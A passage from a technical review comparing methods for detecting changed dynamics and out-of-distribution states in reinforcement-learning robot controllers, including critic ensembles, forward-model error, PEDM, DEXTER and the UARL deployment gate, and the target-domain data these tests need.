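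They repeated the comparison on a simulated one-legged hopper, adding random noise to its recorded actions at four strengths from 0.01 to 1. Dropout again barely distinguished the altered actions from the originals, and the ensemble failed to detect the weaker noise.

This is weaker evidence against critic ensembles than it appears, because the ensemble seems to follow MOPO, an earlier method that trains several networks to predict the next state rather than future reward. The dropout network did predict future reward, so its result bears more directly on critics.

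Zhang and colleagues' method, DARL, measures distance from the data directly. Its uncertainty score is d × log R, where d is the number of dimensions and R is the distance from a new state and action to the k-th nearest recorded example. In the two-band example, where d is 2, an action with R = 0.05 scores 2 × log 0.05, or about −6, and one with R = 1 scores 0. The calculation uses no training targets and doesn't require a network to extrapolate.

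Searching a large dataset this way is slow when each example has many dimensions. DARL therefore compresses each example to fewer than ten numbers with a fixed random network, and limits how much any layer of the network can stretch or shrink distances. On the hopper, DARL detected noise of strength 0.1. It also scored close to or above specialized anomaly detectors on two standard datasets outside robotics.

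Distance from the training data has weaknesses too as a test for deployment. It gives the same score to a harmless change in a sensor reading and a dangerous change of the same size. It also depends only on the state and action, so the heavy robot's extra weight affects the score only after it has led the robot into an unusual state.

### Experiments in which ensembles gave a useful warning

The best evidence for using ordinary ensembles to detect out-of-distribution states comes from Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in one version of an environment and tested whether uncertainty in the agents' value estimates could identify samples from altered versions.

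One environment was a 12-by-4 grid with two rooms, based on a design the same researchers published in 2019. In training, the agent started in the left room and had to reach a goal in the right one. Seven altered versions gradually moved the start to the right and the goal to the left until they had swapped sides. The other environment was LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a rocket on a pad. The pad was in the upper left during training, and five altered versions moved it towards the lower right.

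The ensembles had ten outputs, or heads, on top of shared layers. In some versions each head trained on a random 70% of the data, and in others on all of it. Some also added a fixed random network, called a *prior*, to the trained one. The alternative method was *concrete dropout*, which learns how much of the network to switch off. Uncertainty more than one standard deviation above its average on training samples triggered an alarm.

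Sedlmeier and colleagues scored the alarms by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of altered samples that triggered one. The best score was 0.903, for an ensemble with priors on the most altered version of LunarLander. If half the samples were altered, flagging every sample would score 0.67. Ensemble scores rose with the size of the alterations, while dropout scores varied widely and showed no clear relation to it. The ensembles' uncertainty was also high where the agent earned little reward, as it must be if it is used to decide whether to deploy a policy.

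These results conflict with DARL's less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both papers found dropout unreliable. DARL's ensemble detected unfamiliar states in the line-walking test, and Sedlmeier and colleagues also tested unfamiliar states, using new start, goal and pad positions. DARL's ensemble failed on unfamiliar actions in ordinary states, which Sedlmeier and colleagues did not test. Their agents also gathered their own data during training, while DARL used a fixed dataset. Their best ensemble had two extra sources of variety, the random 70% samples and the priors. Neither group changed the physics, so neither result shows that disagreement among ordinary critics would reveal a heavier body.

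There is also some evidence that even two critics provide useful information. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the gap between two critics within a single training run with the differences between ten separate runs, across 18 control tasks. Tasks with a large gap early in training also tended to have large differences between runs (R² = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This supports using two critics to estimate how much chance affects training on a given task, but it doesn't show that they can identify dangerous states within that task. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) also attributes high disagreement early in training to limited data and untrained critics, whereas a deployment gate has to use critics that have finished training.

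### Newer ensembles and single-network substitutes

Some recent methods deliberately make the critics in an ensemble differ. *Sat-EnQ* (2025) gives each critic a small network and its own replay buffer, so that the critics learn from different data and make different errors. The critics stayed distinct throughout training in its experiments, but the paper does not prove that they must, because a proof would require strong assumptions about the training process. *UACER* (2025) uses a diverse ensemble to keep learning stable while an adversary disturbs the agent. *UNIQ* replaces identical critics with ones that target different parts of the distribution of possible outcomes, which separates uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from randomness in the environment.

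A random prior is a fixed random network added to the learned one. Training makes the learned network offset the random one where there are data. Elsewhere it isn't trained to do so, and the random part remains in the prediction. Even so, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes existing methods of this kind, and ensembles in general, as brittle across environments. It proposes a single network that produces a range of predictions using a specially built prior and an extra random input.

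Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, also do without an ensemble. Their critic predicts the future cost of unsafe behaviour, and they estimate its uncertainty by measuring how strongly the training data constrain the weights behind each prediction. If a critic has two weights and the data constrain only the first, predictions that use only the first weight get low uncertainty and predictions that use only the second get high uncertainty. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this estimate doesn't depend on how several critics were randomly initialised. They use it to make the critic cautious where it is uncertain, and report about 40% fewer safety violations. Here too, uncertainty is used to guide training rather than to trigger a warning.

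UVU, the method of Zanger and colleagues, is the closest substitute for a critic ensemble. It takes a fixed random network g and computes the rewards for which g would be the correct critic, g(s,a) − γg(s',a'). A second network, u, then learns from those rewards as an ordinary critic would. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u ends up equal to g. Otherwise they differ, and the squared difference measures the uncertainty.

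Suppose g is 5 at the current step and 4 at the next, and γ is 0.9. The artificial reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. If u has learned the 4, its target for the current step is 1.4 + 3.6 = 5, which matches g. If the data don't include the policy's next action and u has stayed at 1 there, the target is 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3. The error of 3 at the next step becomes an error of 2.7 at the current step, so missing data at later steps raise uncertainty at earlier ones, as with independent targets.

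Zanger and colleagues tested UVU in a grid world where an agent has to open a door of a given colour. The data came from an expert policy that always failed at certain tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before each attempt, the agent could refuse some of the colours, so it got more reward if it could tell which tasks the data had not prepared it for. The ensembles in the comparison had random priors.

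| Method | Average reward, grid size 5 | Average reward, grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random refusal | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| 3 critics | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| 15 critics | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| 35 critics | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The results on task refusal are good evidence that disagreement can support a decision to block a deployment, since refusing a task is close to making that decision. The number of critics mattered a lot, which is a concern for any gate that uses two. UVU matched the largest ensemble with much less computation. In the idealized theory, however, half of UVU's expected squared error equals the variance of an ordinary ensemble, so UVU would also report low uncertainty where ordinary critics would agree on a wrong value.

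## The case for checking transitions instead of values

A critic's prediction Q(s,a) depends only on the current state and action, and so does the variance across an ensemble. Suppose two logs contain the same posture and the same motor command, one from a robot with the simulated weight and one from a robot carrying five extra kilograms. The first robot rises and the second sags, but the ensemble variance is the same for both entries. The sag can affect the variance only at the next entry, where the sagging posture becomes the current state, and only if the critics disagree about that posture.

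Checking transitions uses the next state, which the critics don't use. An engineer trains a *forward model* on simulator data to predict the next state s' from the state s and action a, then measures how far the recorded next state is from the prediction. If the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones, this error should grow at the first affected step, even when the robot's posture is ordinary.

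### Prediction error against prediction variance

The best-known detector of this kind is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It uses five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the same recorded transitions. Each network predicts a bell curve for every number in the next state, which gives a best guess and a spread for randomness in the outcome. PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, compares all 1,000 with the state that actually followed, and uses the smallest squared error as the anomaly score.

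Suppose the networks predict that the robot's trunk will rise at 0.30 metres per second after a push, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Among 1,000 draws, a few will be as low as 0.27 or as high as 0.33. If the trunk rises at 0.31, some draw almost matches it and the score is close to zero. If the heavier trunk rises at 0.24, the nearest draw is 0.03 away and the score is about 0.0009. The networks' disagreement is the same in both cases, because they made their predictions before the trunk moved.

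Taking the smallest error also allows for randomness that was present in training. On the loose gravel from the earlier example, the foot either holds or slips, and a bell curve wide enough to cover both outcomes produces some draws near each. However, it also produces draws between them, so PEDM might accept an outcome that never occurred in training.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), HalfCheetah, and two simulated robot arms, Pusher and Reacher. They trained a policy on each task, recorded 50 normal episodes, and then introduced a disturbance at a random moment in each test episode. The disturbances were heavier or lighter bodies, external forces, and scaled, shifted or noisy actions. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random disturbed transition higher than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better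 than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

One of their comparisons isolates the effect of using the observed next state. They kept the same networks and severe disturbances but replaced the prediction error with the variance of the draws.

| Score from the same networks | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Error against the observed next state | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

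On two of the four tasks, the variance was no better than guessing. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, confident and wrong predictions under the disturbance, the same shared-error problem that ordinary critic ensembles have. A simpler explanation for Cartpole is their observation that the policy is robust enough to correct the disturbance without leaving the states it saw in training. The networks then have no unfamiliar state to disagree about, even though the cart doesn't move as predicted.

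This variance is an imperfect measure of disagreement between the networks because it also includes the randomness that each network predicts. The comparison is still unusually well controlled, because it keeps the data and the model the same.

A detector with a high AUROC still needs an alarm threshold. Haider and colleagues tried setting it at the largest error on five normal episodes held out from training. This gave an F1 score of 0.92 on Cartpole but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah episodes are 1,000 steps long, against 150 or 200 for the other tasks, so five of them contain more unusually large errors, and the largest sets the threshold too high. Using the mean error instead raised the F1 score on HalfCheetah to 0.83 but lowered it on Cartpole to 0.62. A gate based on transitions therefore has the same calibration problem as one based on critics.

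### A threshold with a known error rate

*Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing an alarm threshold without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. An engineer scores familiar transitions that the model did not train on and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If there are 1,000 scores and the alarm sounds above the 950th, a new transition from the same source as those 1,000 has about a 5% chance of triggering it.

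*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* applies this idea to five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a short code and rebuilds it, using the current state as an extra input. It rebuilds common transitions accurately and rare or altered ones badly, so its error works as an anomaly score. The method raises an alarm only if all five errors reach the threshold.

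The paper claims that the procedure guarantees a true-positive rate (the share of out-of-distribution transitions it catches) of 1 − δ. But the sorted errors all come from the training environment, so they can determine only how often familiar transitions cause an alarm. The detection rate for altered transitions depends on how large their errors are. The threshold is also low when δ is small. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 sorted errors, it is the 50th smallest error, so a single network would also flag about 95% of familiar transitions. The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and it uses five networks partly to reduce them.

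Its comparison of the two signals is more useful than the guarantee. It pairs the variance of value estimates with the likelihood of the observed transition, which gives four combinations.

| Value estimates | Observed transition | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Unlikely | Out-of-distribution |
| Disagree | Likely | Familiar so far, but uncertain states may follow |
| Agree | Unlikely | Changed dynamics, or a highly random step |
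| Agree | Likely | In-distribution |

Critics have the advantage in the second row. With independent targets, their disagreement about later states propagates back to earlier ones, so it can give a warning several steps before a one-step transition test detects a problem. The third row is the heavy robot in an ordinary posture, where critics trained only on the light body still agree.

The experiments in the same paper give some direct evidence about values. One rival detector, a version of Sedlmeier and colleagues' method, used dropout to measure uncertainty in value estimates. On four simulated tasks, its AUROC was 0.755 to 0.877 for unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment, but only 0.376 to 0.669 for changed physical parameters, such as gravity, mass or torque. The autoencoders scored 0.771 to 0.936 on unfamiliar states and 0.696 to 0.860 on changed parameters. This pattern matches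 the prediction in the third row, although Sedlmeier and colleagues had found dropout less reliable than an ensemble. On CartPole, however, a related uncertainty method that randomly removes connections in a network detected changed parameters slightly better than the autoencoders did, at 0.750 against 0.737.

The autoencoders take the two states as input but not the action, on the assumption that the policy under test chose it. That assumption would be false for a target log recorded by an older controller, which might lift a leg where the new policy would push. The resulting transition would look anomalous even if the simulator's physics were perfect. An engineer could avoid this by training the autoencoders on simulator runs of the older controller. PEDM is less affected because it takes the action as an input, but it still needs training data for the actions in the log.

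### Changes that build up over several steps

A one-step test can miss a disturbance that is small at each step but has an unusual pattern over time, such as the steady bias from a smudge on a camera lens. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) studied such disturbances in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies in noisy environments where each step's noise was independent of the last. Partway through a test episode, they made the noise depend on its own earlier values, without making it stronger.

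PEDM was nearly useless here. With noise added to the observations, its average AUROC across three tasks and three noise levels was 0.59, and with noise added to the underlying state it was 0.57. (It did much better in one case, Reacher with observation noise that carried over from each step to the next, where it scored 0.81 to 0.87.)

Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, a detector with no forward model. It takes the last ten values of each number in the state, extracts hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and scores them with an *isolation forest*, a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the training data. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. An extension, DEXTER+C, adds up the amounts by which the scores exceed their normal average,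 so a run of slightly high scores can eventually trigger an alarm. DEXTER beat the other detectors in 30 of 32 settings with correlated noise.

The order reversed for the sudden physical disturbances that Haider and colleagues had used. PEDM was better in nine of ten severe cases on Cartpole and Reacher, mostly by a wide margin. The exception was a severe change of body mass on Reacher, where PEDM scored 0.56 and DEXTER 0.73, which fits poorly with the heavy-robot example. DEXTER was usually better on minor disturbances. Nasvytis and colleagues expected this division because DEXTER needs a window of several steps, and they suggest combining the two methods. But the window doesn't explain why DEXTER scored lower on the severe version of a disturbance than on the minor one in nine of the ten pairs.

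*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics to two: the average of the window and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. The similarity is exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier one, and σ sets the sensitivity. For the window 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, d is 0.01, and with σ = 1 the similarity is 0.99. If the last value jumps to 2.0, d is 2.81 and the similarity falls to 0.06. Isolation forests then score the two numbers as in DEXTER. *DEEDEE* reports about 600 times less computation and accuracy about five percentage points higher on average than strong competing methods.

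Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE uses actions. Both learn what sequences of states normally look like under a particular policy, so a change of policy could trigger them just as a change of physics could. A model that includes the action is the safer choice when the log is old and the policy is new.

### Fifteen detectors on the same runs

Mittag and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training ten policies in each of six simulated environments: LunarLander, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. For every policy, they fitted fifteen detectors to 30 normal episodes and introduced a fault one third of the way through each test episode. They compared each faulty run with a matching normal run at the same time step, so that ordinary changes over an episode did not count as detections.

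They began with nine kinds of fault and chose severity levels by the size of the effect on the recorded data, before looking at any detector's results. Only four passed their checks in all six environments: random sensor noise, sensor readings that dropped to zero, a sudden shift in all the readings, and a stuck actuator. The table below gives the average AUROC over these four faults and five severity levels. The last column gives the share of normal scores that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

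| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Forward and reverse predictions, smoothed | 0.958 | 12.8% |
| ACTI+O | ACTI plus distance from usual states and actions | 0.957 | 13.0% |
| STI | ACTI without the actions | 0.949 | 15.0% |
| PEDM | Smallest error among sampled predictions | 0.917 | 22.0% |
| Forward error | Error of one forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% |
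| DEXTER | Many statistics of a window of states | 0.905 | 20.6% |
| DEXTER+C | Accumulated DEXTER scores | 0.900 | 28.5% |
| Time-series features | A few statistics of a window | 0.898 | 22.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several next-state predictions | 0.864 | 34.5% |
| Occupancy | Distance from usual states and actions | 0.862 | 35.0% |
| State autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the state | 0.861 | 32.9% |
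| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from usual states | 0.827 | 38.5% |
| CUSUM | Accumulated shifts in the readings | 0.740 | 50.5% |
| Density estimate | Rarity of the state | 0.715 | 60.8% |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed at which paths separate | 0.630 | 82.9% |

The ensemble in this table predicts next states, whereas critics predict future rewards. Mittag and colleagues did not test critics, so the result applies to critic disagreement only by analogy. The analogy rests on a shared limitation, since both kinds of ensemble compute a spread at (s,a) without using the observed outcome. But UARL trains its critics to disagree about altered physics, and this ensemble was not trained to do that.

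A single forward model beat ensemble disagreement in all six environments compared, by margins ranging from 0.013 on Breakout to 0.082 on Acrobot. It used about a fifth as many parameters as the ensemble.

ACTI's lead of 0.094 over disagreement exaggerates the advantage of checking outcomes. ACTI has one model that predicts forwards and another that predicts backwards, from s' to s. It takes the difference between their log-likelihoods, on the theory that a transition that is merely hard to predict will be hard in both directions. It then subtracts the usual difference for that time step, divides by the usual standard deviation, and averages the absolute value of the result over the last 20 steps. If the difference is normally 2.0 at step 300, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an observed difference of 3.5 counts as 3.

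When Mittag and colleagues removed the backward model, AUROC did not change significantly and alarms came about two steps sooner, so they recommend the forward-only version. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 at the middle severity level, adjusting for the time step added 0.009, and including the action added 0.010. Much of ACTI's lead over the plain forward model therefore seems to come from smoothing, which might also help a disagreement score. The gap between disagreement (0.864) and the single forward model (0.911) is a fairer estimate of what the observed next state contributes.

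Three of the four common faults corrupt the sensor readings after the run, and only the stuck actuator changes what the body does. A corrupted reading often looks like an unfamiliar state, so even a check that doesn't use the next state can catch it. Changed dynamics are a harder test, and Mittag and colleagues report these faults separately because only some environments could include them. *Scaled dynamics* multiplies every change of state by a constant factor, *gradual drift* introduces the same change slowly, and *delayed observations* replaces each state with one from a few steps earlier.

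| Environment and fault | Distance from usual states | Ensemble disagreement | Forward error | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, scaled dynamics | 0.545 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.533 | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.729 |
| LunarLander, delayed observations | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.688 | 0.733 |
| Acrobot, scaled dynamics | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| Acrobot, gradual drift | 0.522 | 0.563 | 0.798 | 0.894 |
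| Breakout, scaled dynamics | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| Breakout, gradual drift | 0.769 | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.667 |

On LunarLander and Acrobot, critic disagreement scores 0.52 to 0.59, close to chance, while forward error scores 0.63 to 0.87. On Breakout, disagreement scores slightly higher than forward error and much higher than PEDM.

The column for distance from usual states suggests why. This detector uses no information about dynamics, yet disagreement never differs from it by more than 0.05. Both worked when the altered physics pushed the system into unusual states, as on Breakout, and both failed when the states stayed ordinary. The ensemble seems to have detected unfamiliar states, catching changed dynamics only when they led to such states.

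Checking the next state doesn't detect every fault, though. Forward error scored 0.493 on delayed observations in Breakout, and disagreement scored 0.487. No detector scored above 0.65 when Mittag and colleagues altered Acrobot's dynamics only after one particular action.

None of these results covers changed dynamics in a walking robot. Mittag and colleagues excluded the simulations of HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid because scaled dynamics and gradual drift made them numerically unstable at high severity. These environments are the most similar to those in which Danesh and colleagues tested UARL.

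### Changes that do not affect the reward

Defenders of critics can object that a transition test gives a high score to any unexpected movement, even one that doesn't lower the policy's reward. In the PEDM experiments, the severe Cartpole disturbances lowered reward by only 2%, yet PEDM detected them with an AUROC of 0.96. A deployment check based on that score could reject a policy that would have performed almost as well as it did without the disturbances.

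Those experiments show little about how common such needless alarms would be, because Haider and colleagues chose the severe disturbances so that they would visibly affect the policy, and deliberately left out large changes to the physics that don't affect reward. The experiments did include disturbances of about 1%, which hardly changed the reward, and PEDM mostly did not detect them, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.58.

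A test based on values could ignore such changes because, as Xu and colleagues pointed out, different next states can have the same value. If a heavier robot takes slightly longer strides but walks at the requested speed, a forward model has a large error at every step, whereas a good critic gives the longer strides nearly the same value as the original ones.

Critic disagreement doesn't automatically have this advantage. It measures how uncertain the critics are about the reward, not how much reward the policy will lose. Critics that predict low rewards of 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 barely disagree, even though the outcome is bad. Critics can also disagree widely about a state from which the policy would easily recover. The case for using critics therefore depends on whether they are uncertain mainly in states where the policy is likely to lose reward.

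A score can also combine the outcome with its value. On a logged transition, an engineer can compare Q(s,a) with the Bellman target, computed from the recorded next state and the action the new policy would take there. For the heavy robot in the first worked example, the critic predicts 8.2 and the target is 2.8, so the mismatch is 5.4 even if several critics agree on both numbers. For a longer but harmless stride, the mismatch is close to zero. This works only if the critic is accurate at s', which it may not be if s' is unfamiliar. None of the fifteen detectors in the comparison uses rewards, so the comparison doesn't test this kind of score.

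An engineer doesn't have to choose between the signals before collecting data. A log recorded in sequence already contains the state that follows each action, so a forward model and a critic ensemble can score the same target log without another run on the robot. UARL's loop also records the simulator data needed to train the forward model. As the loop widens the range of simulated masses, the engineer can retrain the forward model on the wider range, and its error on the log should fall once the simulated bodies start to move like the real one.

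Low variance among the critics with a high transition error suggests that the simulator's physics are wrong in states the variance test classifies as in-distribution, and that the engineer should correct or widen the simulator before trusting the critics' agreement. High variance with a low transition error suggests that the simulator reproduces the recorded movements accurately but that the critics lack training data for those states or for states that may follow them.

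## What data the test needs from the target domain

UARL needs a recording from the target domain, so another policy has to act there before the candidate policy does. Danesh and colleagues describe their method as working without target domain interactions, which is true only of the candidate policy, since it doesn't act in the target domain until it passes the gate. On the real ANYmal-D, they ran a safe default controller ten times and scored the recordings afterwards. For each simulated target, they ran the behaviour policy for 99 episodes.

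The log needs sensor readings and motor commands but no rewards, because critic variance depends only on states and actions. The commands come from the older controller, so the gate checks whether the critics agree about that controller's actions rather than the candidate's. An engineer could also score the candidate's preferred action in each logged state, because the critics accept any action. This requires no extra data, but it still leaves out the states those actions would lead to.

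### A trusted controller must already exist

Collecting the test's data requires running a controller in the target domain before anyone knows how that domain differs from the simulator. This is easy for a commercial walking robot because the manufacturer supplies a controller. For a newly built machine, or a task such as a long jump that no existing controller performs, there may be no safe way to collect the data.

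The simulated experiments avoid this difficulty. Danesh and colleagues trained their behaviour policy to convergence with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then ran it in the altered simulations to make the target log. A fall in simulation does no damage, but on hardware the same procedure would mean running a learned policy under unfamiliar physics without any check, which the gate is supposed to prevent.

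The robot experiment is more realistic in this respect, but its critics trained on the candidate's own simulated runs, while the log came from the default controller. If the default controller walks in a way the candidate never does, the critics may disagree about the log even where the physics match. A simple control would be to run the default controller in the simulator and score that recording too. If the variance is just as high there, the walking style is responsible, and widening the range of masses is the wrong response.

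### The log must reach the states that matter

Suppose the trusted controller walks slowly and its body's horizontal acceleration never exceeds 2 m/s², while the faster candidate's reaches 5 m/s². Roughly, a foot doesn't slip if the friction coefficient is at least the acceleration divided by gravity, so the trusted controller needs a coefficient of 0.20 and the candidate needs 0.51. On a polished floor with a coefficient of 0.4, the candidate slips and the trusted controller doesn't. The trusted controller's recording from that floor would look almost the same as one from a floor with a coefficient of 0.8, so no score computed from it, by critics or by a forward model, could distinguish the two floors.

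*GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent can miss a change in its environment if its policy never explores the aspect that changed. To avoid this, the paper's agent first finds the training environments that most resemble the new one, then searches for a sequence of actions that makes the new environment behave differently from all of them. If it finds one, it reports the environment as unfamiliar. This is a much stronger test than scoring an old log, but it requires the agent to experiment in the target domain.

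It is possible to calculate how much a log can reveal about a particular physical property. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, fit a simulator to recordings from real legged robots, and they use the *Fisher information* to choose which motions to record. For a single parameter θ it is approximately

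F = (1/σ²) Σ (∂f/∂θ)²,

where f is the predicted next state, σ is the size of the random noise and the sum runs over the recorded steps. No unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below 1/F, so a log in which θ barely affects the motion cannot pin θ down.

One of their parameters, κ, describes how real motors deliver less torque than the controller commands when the command is large. In their model, the delivered torque is κ × tanh(commanded torque/κ). If κ is 40 newton-metres, a command of 10 produces 9.8, a loss of 2%, and a command of 40 produces about 30.5, a loss of 24%. If the change in joint speed is proportional to torque, one step at 40 newton-metres provides about as much information about κ as 1,200 steps at 10. Even a very long log of gentle walking could therefore contain almost no information about how the motors will behave when the candidate jumps.

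Sobanbabu and colleagues found that motions chosen by rules of thumb didn't fully excite the robot's dynamics. They improved the log by optimizing the sequence of commands, such as speeds and turns, that they sent to an already trained walking policy. They avoided training a new policy to explore because that can produce erratic behaviour. An engineer using UARL could similarly make the default controller turn, stop and accelerate as hard as its makers consider safe, instead of recording the same straight walk ten times. This approach is limited because the controller is trusted partly for avoiding demanding motions, which are often the ones in which the candidate would fail.

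### Conditions on the day of recording

The log also has to come from conditions like those the candidate will work in. A log recorded on a dry laboratory floor contains no data about the same floor when it is wet from cleaning, and one recorded with a full battery and cool motors may not represent the end of a long shift. Danesh and colleagues later tried their approved policy on concrete, carpet and epoxy-coated terrazzo with a 3 kg payload, but they don't report which floors and loads the ten logged runs covered. They acknowledge that an incomplete or unrepresentative log can lead to overconfident policies, and suggest collecting more data online to keep the critics' confidence calibrated.

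Even if nothing changes after the recording, a small log will miss rare conditions. If a condition has an independent 1% chance of occurring in each run, the chance that it is absent from all n runs is 0.99ⁿ. The last column below gives the highest per-run rate at which a condition would still have a 5% chance of being absent from the whole log.

| Number of runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 condition | Highest rate that could go unseen 5% of the time |
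|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 26% |
| 99 | 0.37 | 3% |
| 299 | 0.05 | 1% |

Ten runs therefore cannot rule out a hazard that affects a quarter of all runs. The 99 simulated episodes are much better, but they would still miss a condition that occurs in 1 in 100 runs more than a third of the time. An engineer would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of recording that condition at least once, and the test would detect it only if the critics also disagreed about it.

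Recording more steps doesn't help much here. A run with thousands of transitions is still only one sample of payload and floor if neither changes during the run. Ten runs on one afternoon in one corridor may be closer to one independent sample than to ten. The calculation is therefore optimistic for most real logs.

### The simulator must be able to vary whatever is different

Widening a simulated range only helps if the designer has picked the parameter that differs on the real robot, and if the simulator has such a parameter at all. Sobanbabu and colleagues note that simulators typically apply the torque a policy asks for, up to a fixed limit, so the gradual loss of torque in a real motor isn't there to randomize. (Danesh and colleagues reduced this particular problem on ANYmal-D with a neural network that converts the policy's commands into torques.)

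Widening the range of the wrong parameter may keep the candidate policy switched off, but the result is worse if the critics' variance falls anyway. Sontakke and colleagues describe a robot arm that has learned to lift blocks of many weights but fails to lift a light one because its actuator is broken. The arm's observations resemble those it would get from a heavy block. Similarly, a walking robot with a weak motor might sag as if it carried extra weight. If the designer widens the range of masses, the critics train on sagging postures and may come to agree about them, so the gate approves a policy that has learned to handle heavy bodies with healthy motors. That policy may respond to a sagging trunk by pushing harder, which the weak motor can't do.

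Sontakke and colleagues describe a similar error in an aircraft. A controller trained in various crosswinds might mistake an engine failure for a strong wind and send more fuel to the engines. An experienced pilot might yaw the plane from side to side and conclude from the sluggish response that an engine had failed. The yawing separates two explanations that fit the earlier observations equally well. A fixed log can separate them only if the trusted controller happened to make such a movement.

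### Checking the same log again and again

No training step fits the policy or the critics to the target log, but the log determines when the loop stops, and therefore how wide the simulated range becomes and which version of the policy the engineer deploys. Danesh and colleagues state that they use real-world data solely for evaluation. They describe its role more accurately in their list of limitations, where they write that the target data critically influence both uncertainty estimation and policy refinement.

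This is a form of selection, and it makes a pass less convincing, because the loop allows another attempt after each failure but does not recheck a policy that passes. Suppose an unsuitable policy has a 10% chance of passing any one check by luck, perhaps because two critics happen to agree on the recorded states. If the checks were independent, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, over three rounds, and 41% over five. The true increase is probably smaller because successive rounds fine-tune the same critics.

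The usual remedy is to hold out part of the data. With ten recorded runs, an engineer could use five to decide when to stop and score the other five once, at the end. If the critics agree on the first five but not on the second, the agreement was partly a result of choosing when to stop. Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each purpose, and five runs have a 95% chance of missing a condition that occurs in 1 of every 100 runs. Holding out runs also doesn't supply missing speeds or floors, because both halves come from the same controller in the same place.

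### How much interaction other methods need

A trusted controller can also share control with the learned policy while the robot runs, as in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2021). *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) needs no such controller; it runs a small number of guarded trials instead. Other methods, including H2O, RLPD and VGDF (the value-guided filtering method of Xu and colleagues), train directly on target data.

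| Method | What acts in the target domain first | What the target data are used for |
|---|---|---|
| UARL | A trusted controller | Stopping training and approving the policy |
| H2O | A behaviour policy | Training the policy |
| Simulator fitting (Sobanbabu and colleagues) | Existing walking policies with chosen commands | Estimating mass, inertia and motor strength |
| Shared control (Rana and colleagues) | The candidate, mixed with a trusted controller | Choosing each action as the robot moves |
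| SafeAPT | Several candidates, one trial at a time | Predicting which candidate is safe and effective |
| VGDF | The candidate during its own training | Training the policy and a model of the target |

Simulator fitting is the closest alternative to UARL. Sobanbabu and colleagues start the simulator in a recorded state, replay the recorded commands and search for the physical parameters that make the simulated motion match the real one over many steps. They tested the method on a humanoid and on a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying 4.7 kg, about a third of its weight. Policies trained with the fitted parameters outperformed the alternatives by 42% to 63% across their locomotion tasks. The fit doesn't approve or reject a policy, but its remaining error can help with diagnosis. If no mass makes the two motions match, the error suggests that something other than mass is wrong. High critic variance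 is more ambiguous because it could also mean that the controller's style was unfamiliar.

Rana and colleagues accept that the candidate will act on the real robot and limit what it can do. They train several policies and treat the spread of their proposed actions as uncertainty. The robot's action is then a weighted average,

(μ₁σ₂² + μ₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the learned policies' action, and μ₂ and σ₂² those of the handcrafted controller's. Suppose the policies propose 0.24 m/s, the controller proposes 0.10 m/s, and both variances are 0.01. The robot moves at 0.17 m/s. If the policies' variance rises to 0.09, the speed drops to about 0.11 m/s.

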